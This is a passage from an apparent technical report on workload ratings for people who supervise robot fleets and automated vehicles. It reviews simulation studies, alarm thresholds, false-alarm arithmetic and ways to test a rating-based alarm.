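Inserting test events takes the most work of the three checks. Someone has to make the events realistic, and the software has to ensure that no real robot acts on the operator's response. She may miss a real problem while she deals with a test, or dismiss one as a test if she has learned to expect them. Frequent tests also give her more to find, so she may do better than she would on an ordinary quiet shift.

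Infrequent tests provide little information about any one person. Suppose a center gives each operator ten planted events over several weeks and looks into anyone who catches seven or fewer. An operator who normally catches 90% would still be flagged about 7% of the time by chance, and one who normally catches only 70% would be missed about 38% of the time. Planted events are therefore better for comparing the first and fourth hours of a shift across all operators than for deciding whether one person needs relief on a given night.

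The center can log how long each operator takes to act after a robot stops or shows a warning. This costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt her, but quiet shifts, when the center most needs the information, produce the fewest events. A slow response is also ambiguous, because she may have seen the problem at once and decided to let the robot try to solve it. The log should therefore also include when she first opened that robot's camera view. An operator who acted after 60 seconds was probably waiting on purpose if she opened the view after five, but probably hadn't noticed the problem earlier if she opened it after 55.

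## Measuring workload in people who supervise robots

Most of the evidence on workload ratings comes from air traffic control, and a robot supervisor's job only partly resembles a controller's. Researchers have begun to study robot supervisors directly, using simulated cars, drones and trains. Their experiments show how workload changes with the number of robots and the kind of help they need, but provide very little evidence on whether ratings can be used to predict mistakes.

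### How the jobs differ

Answering requests and watching a fleet differ from a controller's job in different ways:

| | Air traffic controller | Adviser who answers requests | Supervisor who watches a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How work arrives | Builds up with the traffic, mostly in view beforehand | One request at a time, without notice | She has to spot the problem herself |
| Whether it can wait | Briefly; aircraft can hold but not stop | Usually, once the robot has stopped safely | Yes if the robot has stopped, no if it is driving into trouble |
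| How much the problems vary | Fairly little; mostly headings, altitudes and handoffs | A lot, from a dark traffic signal to a crash scene | A lot |
| Context she has to rebuild | Little, as long as she keeps the picture | All of it, for every request | Some, each time she turns back to a robot |

The way work arrives matters most for an alarm based on workload ratings. In Edwards and colleagues' Phoenix simulation, controllers' ratings rose slightly before the traffic did. An adviser's ratings can't rise before the next request because she can't see it coming.

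Workload ratings are less closely tied to taskload when robots can wait safely. Each extra aircraft gives a controller more to do right away, but an extra robot in the queue adds little to the work of an adviser who takes one request at a time. If each request takes her 40 seconds, she can finish at most seven in five minutes, whether 10 robots are waiting or 50. Her ratings may level off while the queue keeps growing, so the center has to track the length of the queue separately.

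One reason to use ratings with robot supervisors is that the robots' problems vary. The number of aircraft summarizes an air traffic controller's work fairly well, so Stein's ratings could add little. For robot supervisors, a count of requests gives equal weight to glancing at a traffic signal and finding a route around a crash, while an operator's rating might reflect the difference.

Findings about how well controllers remember their traffic hardly apply to an adviser, because she rebuilds the context for every request. The findings apply better to someone who watches the same 12 robots all evening.

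### Rare requests and hard requests

Complex requests seem especially difficult after a quiet period. In *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) had people use a mock-up of a remote assistance dashboard to resolve problems for simulated vehicles. They varied how often the vehicles asked for help and how complex the requests were, and each participant experienced the different levels.

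People took longer to resolve requests and made more errors when requests were both frequent and complex. They were slower to start on a request after a break when requests were infrequent. They performed worst on several measures when requests were complex but rare. Walocha and colleagues interpret this as an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have not been taking part in a process lose track of it and struggle to rejoin it.

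An alarm triggered only by high ratings would probably miss this problem. Suppose an operator has had one request in the past half hour and has pressed 1 on ISA at every prompt. A vehicle then stops at a flooded junction where a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The operator's workload jumps within seconds. She may give bad advice before the next prompt, and the earlier 1s would be the only warning in her ratings.

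Walocha and colleagues' abstract reports heart and skin sensor measurements but no self-ratings, so it doesn't show which buttons their participants would have pressed. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025) includes self-ratings from 37 of the people who tested Schrank and colleagues' workplace, all with the kind of technical qualification that German law requires of a Technical Supervisor. They solved three remote assistance problems, sometimes while also listening to digits and saying whether each one matched the digit one or two places earlier. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each trial.

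People rated their workload higher and handled the vehicles' requests less well when the memory task was added. But the memory task caused both changes, just as heavy traffic may have caused both the stress and the poorer work in Stein's simulator. The researchers used the ratings to confirm that they had raised workload, not to predict who would do badly. They acknowledge that remembering digits is a poor substitute for the demands of the real job.

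In the same experiment, the three problems took people an average of 32, 51 and 50 seconds, so even in this small set, one request could mean 60% more work than another.

### Several requests at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, gave 23 people one to four simultaneous requests per run from automated vehicles approaching road works. Participants had two minutes in each run to guide all the vehicles through. They were 24 years old on average and had never done remote control work. They used three methods of control: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the vehicle to follow, and choosing from paths that the software suggested. They completed the NASA-TLX after each of the 12 runs.

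The average score on the 20-point scale was 5.5 with one request, 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. People also missed more requests as the number rose, and vehicles waited longer for attention. Each extra request added less to the score than the one before, as we would expect if a waiting vehicle causes worry but little work. The two-minute limit may also explain this, since people who are already working as hard as they can can't do any more.

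The method of control mattered almost as much as the number of vehicles. Scores averaged 6.1 when people chose a suggested path, 8.0 when they placed points and 9.7 when they drew the path. At the starting zoom level, each vehicle needed at least ten paths if people drew them but only three if they chose them, so four vehicles could require 40 actions in two minutes or 12, depending on the software. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) similarly found that people playing a virtual-reality herding game reported less workload when they gave a robot "sheepdog" general commands than when they steered it with a joystick. A center that allows each operator a fixed number of robots should reconsider that number whenever the software changes.

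Workload scores also varied widely between people. With four requests, their standard deviation was 4.4 points, slightly more than the average score rose from one request to four. Some of this spread comes from combining the three control methods. But waiting times also varied most with four requests, and Colley and colleagues suggest that people differed in capacity or in how they worked. If so, a fixed limit of three requests would be too high for some operators and too low for others, which is a reason to ask each operator how she is coping.

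Colley and colleagues did not check whether the people who gave high ratings were the ones who missed requests. Their anonymized data are public, so another researcher could check this. It would be more useful to test whether a high rating after one run predicted missed requests in the next. People gave the ratings after each run, so a link within the same run would not show that high ratings can warn of missed requests in advance.

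Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and favor two because they say satisfaction peaked there. But lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and one request scored lower than two, so participants were apparently most satisfied with one.

### Watching without helping

Estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University attribute much of this disagreement to experiments that mixed watching vehicles with helping them. Their 24 participants only watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars, in separate 15-minute sessions, and decided which cars needed a human. An imaginary colleague would then take over.

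Participants had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and hand over cars that did not need help. According to the abstract, people could manage temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), a press release, describes a considerable drop. Perhaps the average fell but not by a statistically significant amount. The results are too unclear for a center to plan on nine cars per person.

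The best number of cars per operator also depends on how often a car might need help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a second paper on the same experiment, Bogg and Birrell (2026) explain that each car got into such a situation about once every ten minutes, so someone watching five cars faced one every two minutes. If real cars did so only once an hour, an operator would need to watch 30 to face as many.

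*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review by Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues, reports that some companies propose having one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. They warn that remote operators' attention becomes fragmented and that they have less capacity to step in on time. Screen space is a problem as well as the number of incidents. Bogg and Birrell's participants could see every car's video on one 50-inch screen, but 30 feeds would be tiny. However, Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person oversaw more than 100 ground and aerial robots without undue workload. Both findings could be right if the swarm's supervisor did not have to watch each robot.

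Bogg and Birrell's second paper also looks at why people intervened unnecessarily. The screen normally put an amber border around a car's video once the car had been still for ten seconds. In the last event of each trial, the researchers left the border out for one car, expecting people to miss more problems, but people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. More than half of all unnecessary interventions came when a car had stopped to let passengers in or out, which took 45 seconds on average.

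Bogg and Birrell think an unexplained stop creates pressure to act, and that the border reassured people that the car "knew" it had stopped. They found a correlation of .83 between the length of a stop and the chance that people would intervene. Some of that correlation would arise anyway, because a longer stop gives people more time to press the button. The missing border also came only at the end of a trial, when people may have been more impatient.

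If uncertainty drives these interventions, a low workload rating won't show whether an operator is prone to them. The center should count the handovers that the operator's colleagues judge unnecessary. Bogg and Birrell also measured perceived workload, but their abstract doesn't give the scale or timing of the ratings, and it reports no test of whether the ratings predicted bad decisions.

### When the number of robots changes

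Fleets can grow or shrink during a shift as robots break down or return to work. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change itself affects workload. In two online studies, they showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colors flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and at the end participants reported its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied from 4 to 24. Although each rating followed a clip, the ratings were frequent enough to resemble ones taken during a longer task.

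Small changes in the number of drones affected people's workload ratings but had little effect on their accuracy. People tended to rate watching 12 drones as slightly less work just after watching 10, and slightly more just after watching 14, than when the number had stayed at 12. When the number changed by eight or more, the effect on ratings faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

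Hunt and colleagues attribute this to effort that partly lingers after a small decrease but resets after a big change. People may instead have started from their previous rating and not adjusted it enough, which would produce the same pattern without any lingering effort. This might also help explain why Edwards and colleagues' controllers gave higher ratings in the quiet period after a peak than in the one before.

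Someone who went from 8 drones to 16 was less accurate than someone who had already been watching 16, but did not rate the work as any harder. Under either explanation, a manager who relied on the ratings could miss this difference. For example, if a center gives an operator eight more robots because a colleague has gone home, her next few ratings may look normal for 16 robots even though she is missing more than usual.

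The evidence is weak because Hunt and colleagues compared averages on graphs and reported no significance tests. They also did not test whether a rating predicted an error on a later clip, although their data seem well suited to that test. They admitted only people who had varied their ratings during practice, but a center can't exclude an operator who presses 3 every time.

### Controllers of automated trains

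Automating the vehicles can increase the work of the people who coordinate them. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, describe a Dutch simulation of the railway around Schiphol Airport. It involved 13 traffic controllers, who set routes, 6 network controllers, who reschedule and cancel trains, and 7 drivers. In the automated sessions, software drove every train while the driver monitored it from the cab. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session, not during it:

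| | Delays, current trains | Delays, automated trains | Disruption, current trains | Disruption, automated trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Ratings were significantly higher with automated trains when a few trains were late. They did not differ significantly in the disruption scenario, in which police held a train at the airport and a switch failed elsewhere. Some averages are based on very few people, and only three drivers rated the session with delays and automated trains.

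The controllers blamed the planning software and procedures. Traffic controllers normally deal with a delay locally, without changing the timetable. Automated trains follow the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan. Both groups reported having more actions to perform. The air traffic controllers in Willems and Heiney's study also gave higher workload ratings when they had more automation, though that software was a tool for the controllers themselves.

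The automated sessions always came after lunch and repeated the morning's scenarios. Participants said knowing the scenarios made them easier, so the true increase in workload may have been larger. But they may also have been tired by then, and they had only just learned the new functions.

Dressler and colleagues also planned to measure performance, but technical faults forced them to pause some of the runs, so they did not analyze the performance logs. The experiment therefore can't show whether the controllers with higher ratings made more mistakes. The ratings were still useful because, together with the discussions afterward, they revealed a mismatch between the software and people's roles before any real passengers depended on the software.

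### Ratings given during simulated supervision

Some researchers have collected ratings while people supervised a simulated system. For *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), participants used a NASA program that combines several tasks, including a tracking task and one involving a set of pumps. In the easiest condition, the tracking ran automatically and no pumps failed. In the hardest, participants did the tracking by hand while two or more pumps failed.

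Participants rated six kinds of workload (cognitive, motor, tactile, auditory, speech and visual) aloud from 1 to 5. They did this three times in each condition on the first day and every five minutes on the second. The researchers also used the NASA-TLX. On a live shift, six ratings every five minutes would mean 72 an hour. The researchers aimed to estimate workload from people's speech, not to find out whether the ratings predicted mistakes.

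In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft in a modified version of the same program. The researchers trained their system to predict workload values that a computer model had calculated from the tasks. Such a model gives two people with the same tasks the same value. The system could therefore learn to recognize a demanding set of tasks, but this training wouldn't teach it to detect when one person struggles with tasks that another finds easy.

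*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, used the Bedford scale for workload and three seven-point questions for situation awareness. The awareness score adds people's ratings of their available attention and their understanding of the situation, then subtracts their rating of the task's demands. For example, two operators might both answer 5 for attention and 6 for understanding, but one rates demand at 2 and the other at 6. Their awareness scores would be 9 and 5, although they report understanding the situation equally well. A center that used this score would find lower awareness at higher workload partly because the score subtracts demand.

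### What companies and regulators have published

Swiss rules that took effect in March 2025 require an operator in Switzerland to monitor driverless vehicles in real time. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, Sauvain interviewed Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, who led a study of remote operation for the federal roads office. They explain that one operator can monitor several vehicles but can assist or drive only one at a time. This limit applies to taskload rather than workload.

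Scherwey and Murri expect larger fleets to put more strain on staff through time pressure, too much information and stress. They recommend automated suggestions, training and "organizational relief", but in the interview they name no method for measuring the strain. A center in Britain should consult BSI Flex 1887, a guide to human factors in remote operation that the British Standards Institution published in 2025.

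None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey mentioned collecting workload ratings during a shift, but some may still collect them. Companies that won't disclose how often their vehicles request help might also keep workload ratings private.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose operators' workload. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the ratio of operators to vehicles affects profitability. Ratings that showed operators were overloaded would be an argument for hiring more of them.

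Markey sent his questions to companies with driverless road vehicles, so the replies don't cover centers that supervise drones or humanoid robots. Someone setting up a rating scheme for such a center should ask existing centers privately whether they collect ratings during shifts, how many prompts go unanswered, and whether anyone has compared the ratings with later mistakes.

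## Setting a rule for when ratings should raise an alarm

A shift manager with 20 operators can't weigh every workload rating as it arrives, so she needs a rule for which ones should alert her. Because none of the studies described so far shows which ratings come before errors, the center's first rule will be a guess, and the center has to test it.

### A fixed level

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever someone's rating reaches a fixed level, such as 4 on ISA. Researchers call the level at which workload becomes unacceptable a "redline". Hagl, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident*, place it where people can no longer make up for excessive demands by changing how they work, but say it is hard to quantify. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, calls the redlines of overload and underload "elusive".

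A few researchers have nonetheless suggested a redline of 40, give or take 10, on the 0-to-100 SWAT scale, based mostly on laboratory tasks. A later experiment with an air-to-ground combat task, which did measure performance, found a limit in the same range. But the range is wide, and nobody can convert a SWAT score into an ISA rating.

EUROCONTROL's CAPAN method, used for planning airspace, simulates the traffic in a sector and adds up the time the controller's tasks would take. A total of 42 minutes in an hour (70%) counts as overload, and 32 to 41 minutes as heavy load. The remaining 30% is for general radar monitoring and recovery. EUROCONTROL settled on 70% by adjusting the method alongside simulations with real controllers.

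Under that rule, a robot adviser who needs 40 seconds per request would be overloaded at 63 requests an hour, although she could at most finish 90. The "ordinary afternoon" of 50 requests at the start of the invented example would already count as heavy load. But an adviser who has nothing to monitor between requests may not need to keep 30% of her time free. The limit also applies to taskload, so it would be the same for everyone.

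Hagl and colleagues set limits on ratings themselves. Controllers in upper airspace normally need a separate endorsement for each sector they work. The German Aerospace Center has built a tool that uses a controller's past experience to judge whether he could handle a sector without one. Seventeen controllers at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre tried it in a simulator. Each worked two runs on sectors he was endorsed for and three on unfamiliar ones, including some that the tool had judged him "not able" to work. After each 40-minute run, he rated three statements about his workload from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

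| Average rating | Endorsed sector | Unfamiliar, "able" | Unfamiliar, "not able" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to engage mental resources strongly | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Could cope with standard tasks | 5.74 | 4.95 | 4.87 |
| Could have managed for a normal work period | 5.71 | 4.37 | 4.32 |

The researchers decided beforehand that average ratings had to stay on the favorable side of the scale and that heart rate variability could not differ significantly from the endorsed runs. They report that even the "not able" runs met these limits. This seems to be a mistake, because agreeing with the statement about mental resources is unfavorable, and those runs averaged 4.06, past the midpoint of 3.5. The "able" runs averaged 3.47, just within the limit.

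An average rating can also meet the limit when some individual ratings don't. In the "able" runs, ratings for managing a normal work period averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 1.21, which is possible only if some controllers answered 3 or lower. A limit on averages may be enough to decide whether to keep developing a tool, but an operations center has to spot the individual who is struggling.

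The bigger problem is that the study can't show how high ratings get before errors begin, because no controller caused a safety event in any run.

Researchers have a better basis for setting a limit on sleepiness ratings than on ISA ratings, which have no comparable cutoff. Marsman, Bos and colleagues (2025), in *Results and implications of objective fatigue and performance measurements*, cite work linking the top two of the nine levels on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale to a high probability of accidents in simulators.

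Marsman and colleagues also show how a fixed level can fail. They collected ISA ratings about once an hour from 20 controllers on real shifts at five European air traffic providers. The 105 ratings averaged 2.20, and nobody pressed 5, so an alarm set at 5 would never have sounded. Most of the shifts were at night, when traffic was often light, so perhaps nobody was overloaded.

But Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues had the same difficulty in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, even though they had designed the traffic to be heavy. Their 18 Swedish controllers used a ten-level scale. The researchers had planned to treat ratings of 4 to 6, which mean coping only by reducing capacity, as medium workload, and ratings of 7 to 9, which mean working with reduced situation awareness, as high. Very few ratings exceeded 4, so they redefined "high"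 as 4 or more. Like Fincannon and Ahlstrom, they attribute the low ratings partly to experience with heavy traffic, but they also suspect that some controllers underreport their workload to look capable.

A center should collect ratings for a few weeks before it chooses the rating that will raise an alarm. For ISA, 4 is a sensible first guess because the description of that rating includes being unable to continue for long.

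### A change from the person's usual rating

Suppose Maria usually presses 2 and Tom usually presses 4. A rule that raises an alarm at 4 will flag Tom for most of every shift, and his manager will soon ignore the alarms. A rule that raises an alarm when someone goes two levels above their usual rating will flag Maria when she presses 4. It can never flag Tom, even if his ratings are accurate and he is the one who needs help, because the ISA scale stops at 5.

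The center could combine the two rules by raising an alarm at any 5, and at a 4 from anyone who usually presses 3 or lower. Someone who usually presses 4 needs a conversation about her job or how she uses the scale, but that can wait until after her shift.

A personal baseline can also drift. If an operator is overloaded every night for a month, 4 becomes her usual rating and no longer triggers the alarm. The center can prevent this by calculating the baseline from a fixed set of ordinary shifts with a known number of requests. Hagl and colleagues did something similar when they compared each controller's unfamiliar sectors with his endorsed ones.

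Another option is to raise an alarm for the highest 5% of each person's ratings. This treats Maria and Tom equally, but it produces about as many alarms in an easy month as in a terrible one. It also doesn't suit a five-level scale, since an operator may give her highest rating 15% of the time.

Controllers' individual baselines matter much more for heart rate variability than for workload ratings. In the German study, lasting differences between controllers accounted for 87% of the variation in heart rate variability that remained after allowing for the type of sector. For the three workload statements, they accounted for between 1% and 40%. A fixed limit on heart rate variability would therefore mostly pick out the same people every day. A fixed limit on ratings would be less unfair, although Fürstenau and Radüntz's controllers differed by more than two ISA levels in the same traffic.

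### One high rating or several

A single 4 may mean that an operator had a bad minute, misread the scale or hit the wrong key. Waiting for two high ratings in a row before raising an alarm filters out many of these cases. It also delays the alarm by one interval and misses any overload too short to produce two high ratings, though help would usually arrive too late for such a short overload anyway.

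The Maastricht center has let the number of aircraft in a sector go above a "sustained" limit for up to five minutes, but never above a higher peak limit. The equivalent rule for ISA would raise an alarm at the first 5 or the second 4 in a row.

Requiring high ratings to be consecutive can be too strict. An operator who presses 4, 3, 4, 3, 4 is having a difficult time but would never set off the alarm. Requiring only two of the last three ratings to be high would catch her, but it would also produce more false alarms.

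### Missing answers

The treatment of missing answers can decide whether an alarm sounds at all. In the earlier example of an hour with two missed prompts, the operator pressed 4 at 2:25, didn't answer at 2:30 or 2:35, and pressed 4 again at 2:40. Suppose the center requires two high ratings in a row:

| How the rule treats a missing answer | When the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| As a low rating | Never |
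| Ignores it and waits for the next rating | 2:40, when the rush is nearly over |
| As a high rating | 2:30 |

Counting every missing answer as a high rating works best here but would be a bad general rule. If 20 operators each get 15 prompts an hour for eight hours and miss 3% of the prompts for harmless reasons, the center will record 72 false high ratings a day.

A compromise is to let a missing answer continue a run of high ratings but not start one. This rule still raises an alarm at 2:30. When a missing answer follows a low rating, the manager should instead check the log of finished requests, and then the operator's desk and equipment if the log doesn't explain why the answer is missing.

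### A separate rule for underload

Low ratings need their own rule, because taking work away from a bored operator would make things worse. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on lapses of attention, describes reduced alertness in light traffic and slower responses when automation handles routine tasks. It adds that the supervisor, like the controller, may not notice the decline.

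A single 1 on ISA is harmless. The alarm should go off after a long run of low ratings, perhaps 45 minutes without anything above a 1, if the log also shows few or no actions. It should lead to a check like those described earlier, such as asking the operator which robot is stopped. Setting the threshold at 2 instead of 1 would cause constant alarms on quiet shifts. The controllers in Marsman and colleagues' study gave an average rating of 2.20, so they would have set off the alarm through much of the night.

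The 45-minute figure is a guess. Young discusses a theory that people's attentional capacity can shrink when a task is undemanding, but he also raises the possibility that underload is specific to automation. If so, the center can't get the right number for robot supervisors from air traffic research and will have to find it by comparing how well its operators do on planted problems after quiet periods of different lengths.

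### Why most alarms will be false

Even a fairly accurate rule will produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a center has 20 operators who each give 15 ratings an hour for eight hours, or 2,400 ratings a day. One rating in 1,000 is followed by an error before the next prompt, which makes 2.4 errors a day. If the center's rule raises an alarm before 60% of errors and before 5% of the periods without one, it will average about 1.4 correct alarms and 120 false alarms a day.

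On an average day, the rule raises an alarm before 1.44 of the 2.4 errors. It also raises one in 5% of the 2,397.6 periods without an error, which adds about 120 false alarms. The manager gets about 121 alarms a day, or one every four minutes, and only 1.2% of them come before an error.

In general, let *E* be the share of ratings followed by an error, *C* the share of errors that the rule fires before (its catch rate), and *F* the share of error-free periods in which it fires anyway. Out of *N* ratings, *N* × *E* precede an error, and *C* of those raise an alarm. The other *N* × (1 − *E*) precede no error, and *F* of those raise an alarm too. Dividing the useful alarms by all the alarms, *N* cancels out:

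Share of alarms that precede an error = (C × E) / [C × E + F × (1 − E)]

Now suppose the center requires two high ratings in a row, which lowers the catch rate to 40% and the false alarms to 1% of error-free periods:

| | One high rating | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with an alarm beforehand, per day | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Errors without one, per day | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| False alarms per day | 119.9 | 24.0 |
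| All alarms per day | 121 | 25 |
| Share of alarms that precede an error | 1.2% | 3.8% |

The stricter rule removes four-fifths of the alarms but misses an extra error every two days. (If successive ratings were unrelated, requiring two would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25%. The example uses 1% because a person who presses 4 now is likely to press 4 again.)

Improving the catch rate would hardly help. If the rule fired before every error but still fired in 5% of error-free periods, only 2% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at a catch rate of 60%, the rule could fire in at most 0.06% of error-free periods, or about one in 1,700, and no workload scale is likely to be that precise.

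Other warning systems have the same difficulty. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, even sensitive alarms with few false detections will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the likely result as a "cry-wolf effect", in which people learn to ignore the warnings. It also cites Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person with an automatic alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent.

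### When false alarms are worth having

An alarm that is wrong 99% of the time can still be worthwhile if the response is cheap. People accept this with smoke detectors, which go off far more often for burnt toast than for fires. The response to an alarm pays for itself on average when:

share of alarms that precede an error × chance that the response prevents the error × cost of the error > cost of the response

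Suppose an error costs the invented center $500 on average, and any response to an alarm prevents half the errors that would have followed. Under the rule that needs one high rating, each response saves an average of 0.012 × 0.5 × $500, or about $3. Under the stricter rule it saves nearly $10. Under either rule, it is worth briefly holding back one unimportant request, which might cost $1, but not sending in a relief at $40.

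The response also affects which rule is better:

| | Errors prevented per day | Net benefit per day, $1 response | Net benefit per day, $40 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high rating | 0.72 | $239 | −$4,493 |
| Two in a row | 0.48 | $215 | −$757 |

If each response costs $1, the looser rule is slightly better despite its 120 false alarms a day. It loses this advantage once a response costs more than about $1.25. A center could therefore use both rules, letting software make small adjustments after one high rating and involving a person only after two.

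These sums leave out the cry-wolf effect. If the manager has to read and approve each of the 121 alarms, she will probably start approving them at a glance, as an overloaded operator does with robots' proposals. The looser rule makes sense only if nobody has to look at its alarms. The sums also treat all errors as costing $500. A center where one error in a thousand injures someone should do a separate calculation that includes injuries, and may well decide that the $40 relief is justified.

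### How long it takes to test a rule

All of this depends on the catch rate, which is the hardest number to find out. The usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage gives the number of errors the center needs to observe. For a true catch rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, it is:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 errors

At 2.4 errors a day, the invented center would need 38 days of data to estimate what share of errors the rule fires before, and even then it could only narrow the share to between 50% and 70%. If errors were 100 times rarer, or about one every six weeks, it would need over ten years of data, and its robots, software and staff would have changed by then.

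The 92 errors also have to be reasonably independent. If a third of them came from one confusing intersection in a single week, the center would have learned mostly about that intersection. Spread among 20 operators, 92 errors average fewer than five each, far too few to estimate a separate catch rate for each person.

False alarms are much easier to count, because nearly every rating provides information about them. If ratings were independent, the 2,400 collected in a single day would be enough to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point. One busy hour produces a string of high ratings, so the estimate takes longer, but a few weeks should be enough. A center can therefore reject a rule that raises too many false alarms long before it can show that a rule catches errors.

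Trying many rules on the same data and keeping the best makes that rule look better than it is. With 20 candidate rules and 92 errors, one rule is likely to do well by luck. The center should choose its rule using one set of shifts and measure the rule's catch rate on another, which doubles the time needed to about 77 days.

### A trial with silent alarms

The safest way to test a rule is to have the software record when it would have raised an alarm, without alerting anyone. As in the early-warning test described above, managers shouldn't see the ratings, and operators must be able to ask for relief as usual. Operators also need to know that nobody is watching their ratings, because otherwise someone might press 5 and wait for help.

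Before the trial starts, the center should write down the alarm rule, the definition of an error, and how soon after an alarm an error must occur to count. If it decides afterward, an analyst who wants the alarm to work can find a reason to count an error that occurred 25 minutes later. The people who judge whether an operator made a mistake shouldn't know whether the alarm fired. They should also review a random sample of ordinary decisions, because they will miss errors that nobody noticed if they look only at cases someone complained about.

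The trial needs a comparison for the rule, so the software can record when two simpler alarms would have fired, one based on queue length and the other on how long the operator has been working. If the queue alarm catches as many errors as the rule with the same number of false alarms, there is no reason to interrupt operators for ratings.

A good result might not last once the alarms are real, because an operator may rate her workload differently when she knows a 5 will bring a manager to her desk. The center also can't measure the catch rate the same way once its responses to alarms start preventing errors.

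The center could instead respond to a random half of the alarms and compare how many errors follow in each half. If it used the stricter rule and responding prevented half the errors, it would need about 2,400 alarms, or a little over three months, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ignoring half the alarms is acceptable when an error makes a delivery late, but not when it could get someone hurt.

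### Using near misses instead

A center with very few errors could count near misses, such as bad advice that the robot's safety system blocked. If the center that needed a ten-year trial had ten times as many near misses as errors, its trial would take about one year.

The main risk is that near misses have different causes from serious errors. An operator may often make small slips because she is rushing, while her rare serious mistakes come from misunderstanding an unusual scene. An alarm that predicted the slips could then be useless for predicting the mistakes. Some near misses are also signs of good work, such as when an operator notices her own bad instruction and cancels it within three seconds.

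Relying on operators to report near misses adds another problem, because busy operators have less time to report them. Suppose 40 out of 100 near misses follow a high rating. If operators report half of those 40 but 90% of the other 60, the center will receive 20 reports of near misses that followed a high rating and 54 of the rest. It will conclude that high ratings came before 27% of near misses, when the true figure is 40%. Automatic logging avoids this if the software can detect near misses without human help.

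Near misses are still useful for ruling out ratings as a warning sign. If ratings don't rise even before small mistakes, the center has little reason to spend years checking whether they rise before large ones.

### Queues and task counts

The easiest alternative to asking operators for ratings is to count their work. Some researchers use queueing models, which treat the controller as a server and the tasks as customers waiting in line. *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings* (Crutchfield and Rosenberg, 2007) compared this approach with simpler counts of aircraft and radio calls, and with models of how people use their eyes, ears, hands and attention. Two former controllers rated the workload as they watched a simulated controller handle two traffic scenarios. The models that best explained the ratings included the number of activities weighted by priority.

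This is modest evidence, because there were only two raters and neither was doing the work. But a robot center already has the data to try the approach. Ten robots waiting in a parking lot might count for less than one blocking an ambulance. The center could also track the share of each operator's time spent on requests, as EUROCONTROL does for simulated controllers.

In *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, a model estimated the workload of professional helicopter pilots in realistic simulated flights. Information about the flight's operation predicted workload better than the pilots' physiological signals did.

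But a queue doesn't show that Tom is tired, or that the request on an operator's screen is unusual. It makes sense to build the queue alarm first, then test whether ratings catch errors it misses.

### Eyes, hearts and voices

Sensors are an attractive replacement for ratings because they can measure an operator continuously without asking her anything. Eye tracking has produced the most impressive figures. Lemetti and colleagues placed a tracker below the radar screen and recorded pupil size, blinks, other eye movements and head movements. The controllers rated their workload aloud every three minutes. The researchers then trained several kinds of software to detect from the recordings whether a rating was below 4.

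The best version compared each three-minute period with the most similar ones in its training data. It scored .870 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when software misses cases or raises false alarms. A version that used only seven measurements scored .864. Variation in the pupils and head movements was often more informative than their averages.

Those figures would probably be lower for a new operator. The researchers pooled periods from all 18 controllers before splitting them into training and test data, so the software was tested on people whose other periods were in its training data. High ratings were also scarce, making up 20% of the periods in the heavy scenario and almost none elsewhere, or very roughly 50 out of 667. The F1 figure averages the results for high and low workload, so it doesn't show how many of those 50 the software identified.

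Marsman and colleagues found no significant correlation on real shifts between controllers' workload ratings and how often or how long they blinked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Swedish result, because workload on those shifts was mostly low and varied little, leaving less for any measure to detect. The researchers also didn't compare the ratings with pupil size or head movements.

Their experience shows how much harder eye tracking is outside a simulator. On average, only 42.7% of the data in the periods they analyzed was usable, mainly because the tracker lost sight of the controller's eyes, such as when he looked away from the screen. A tracker would have the same problem with an operator who uses three monitors. They consider the methods impractical for air traffic providers to run themselves.

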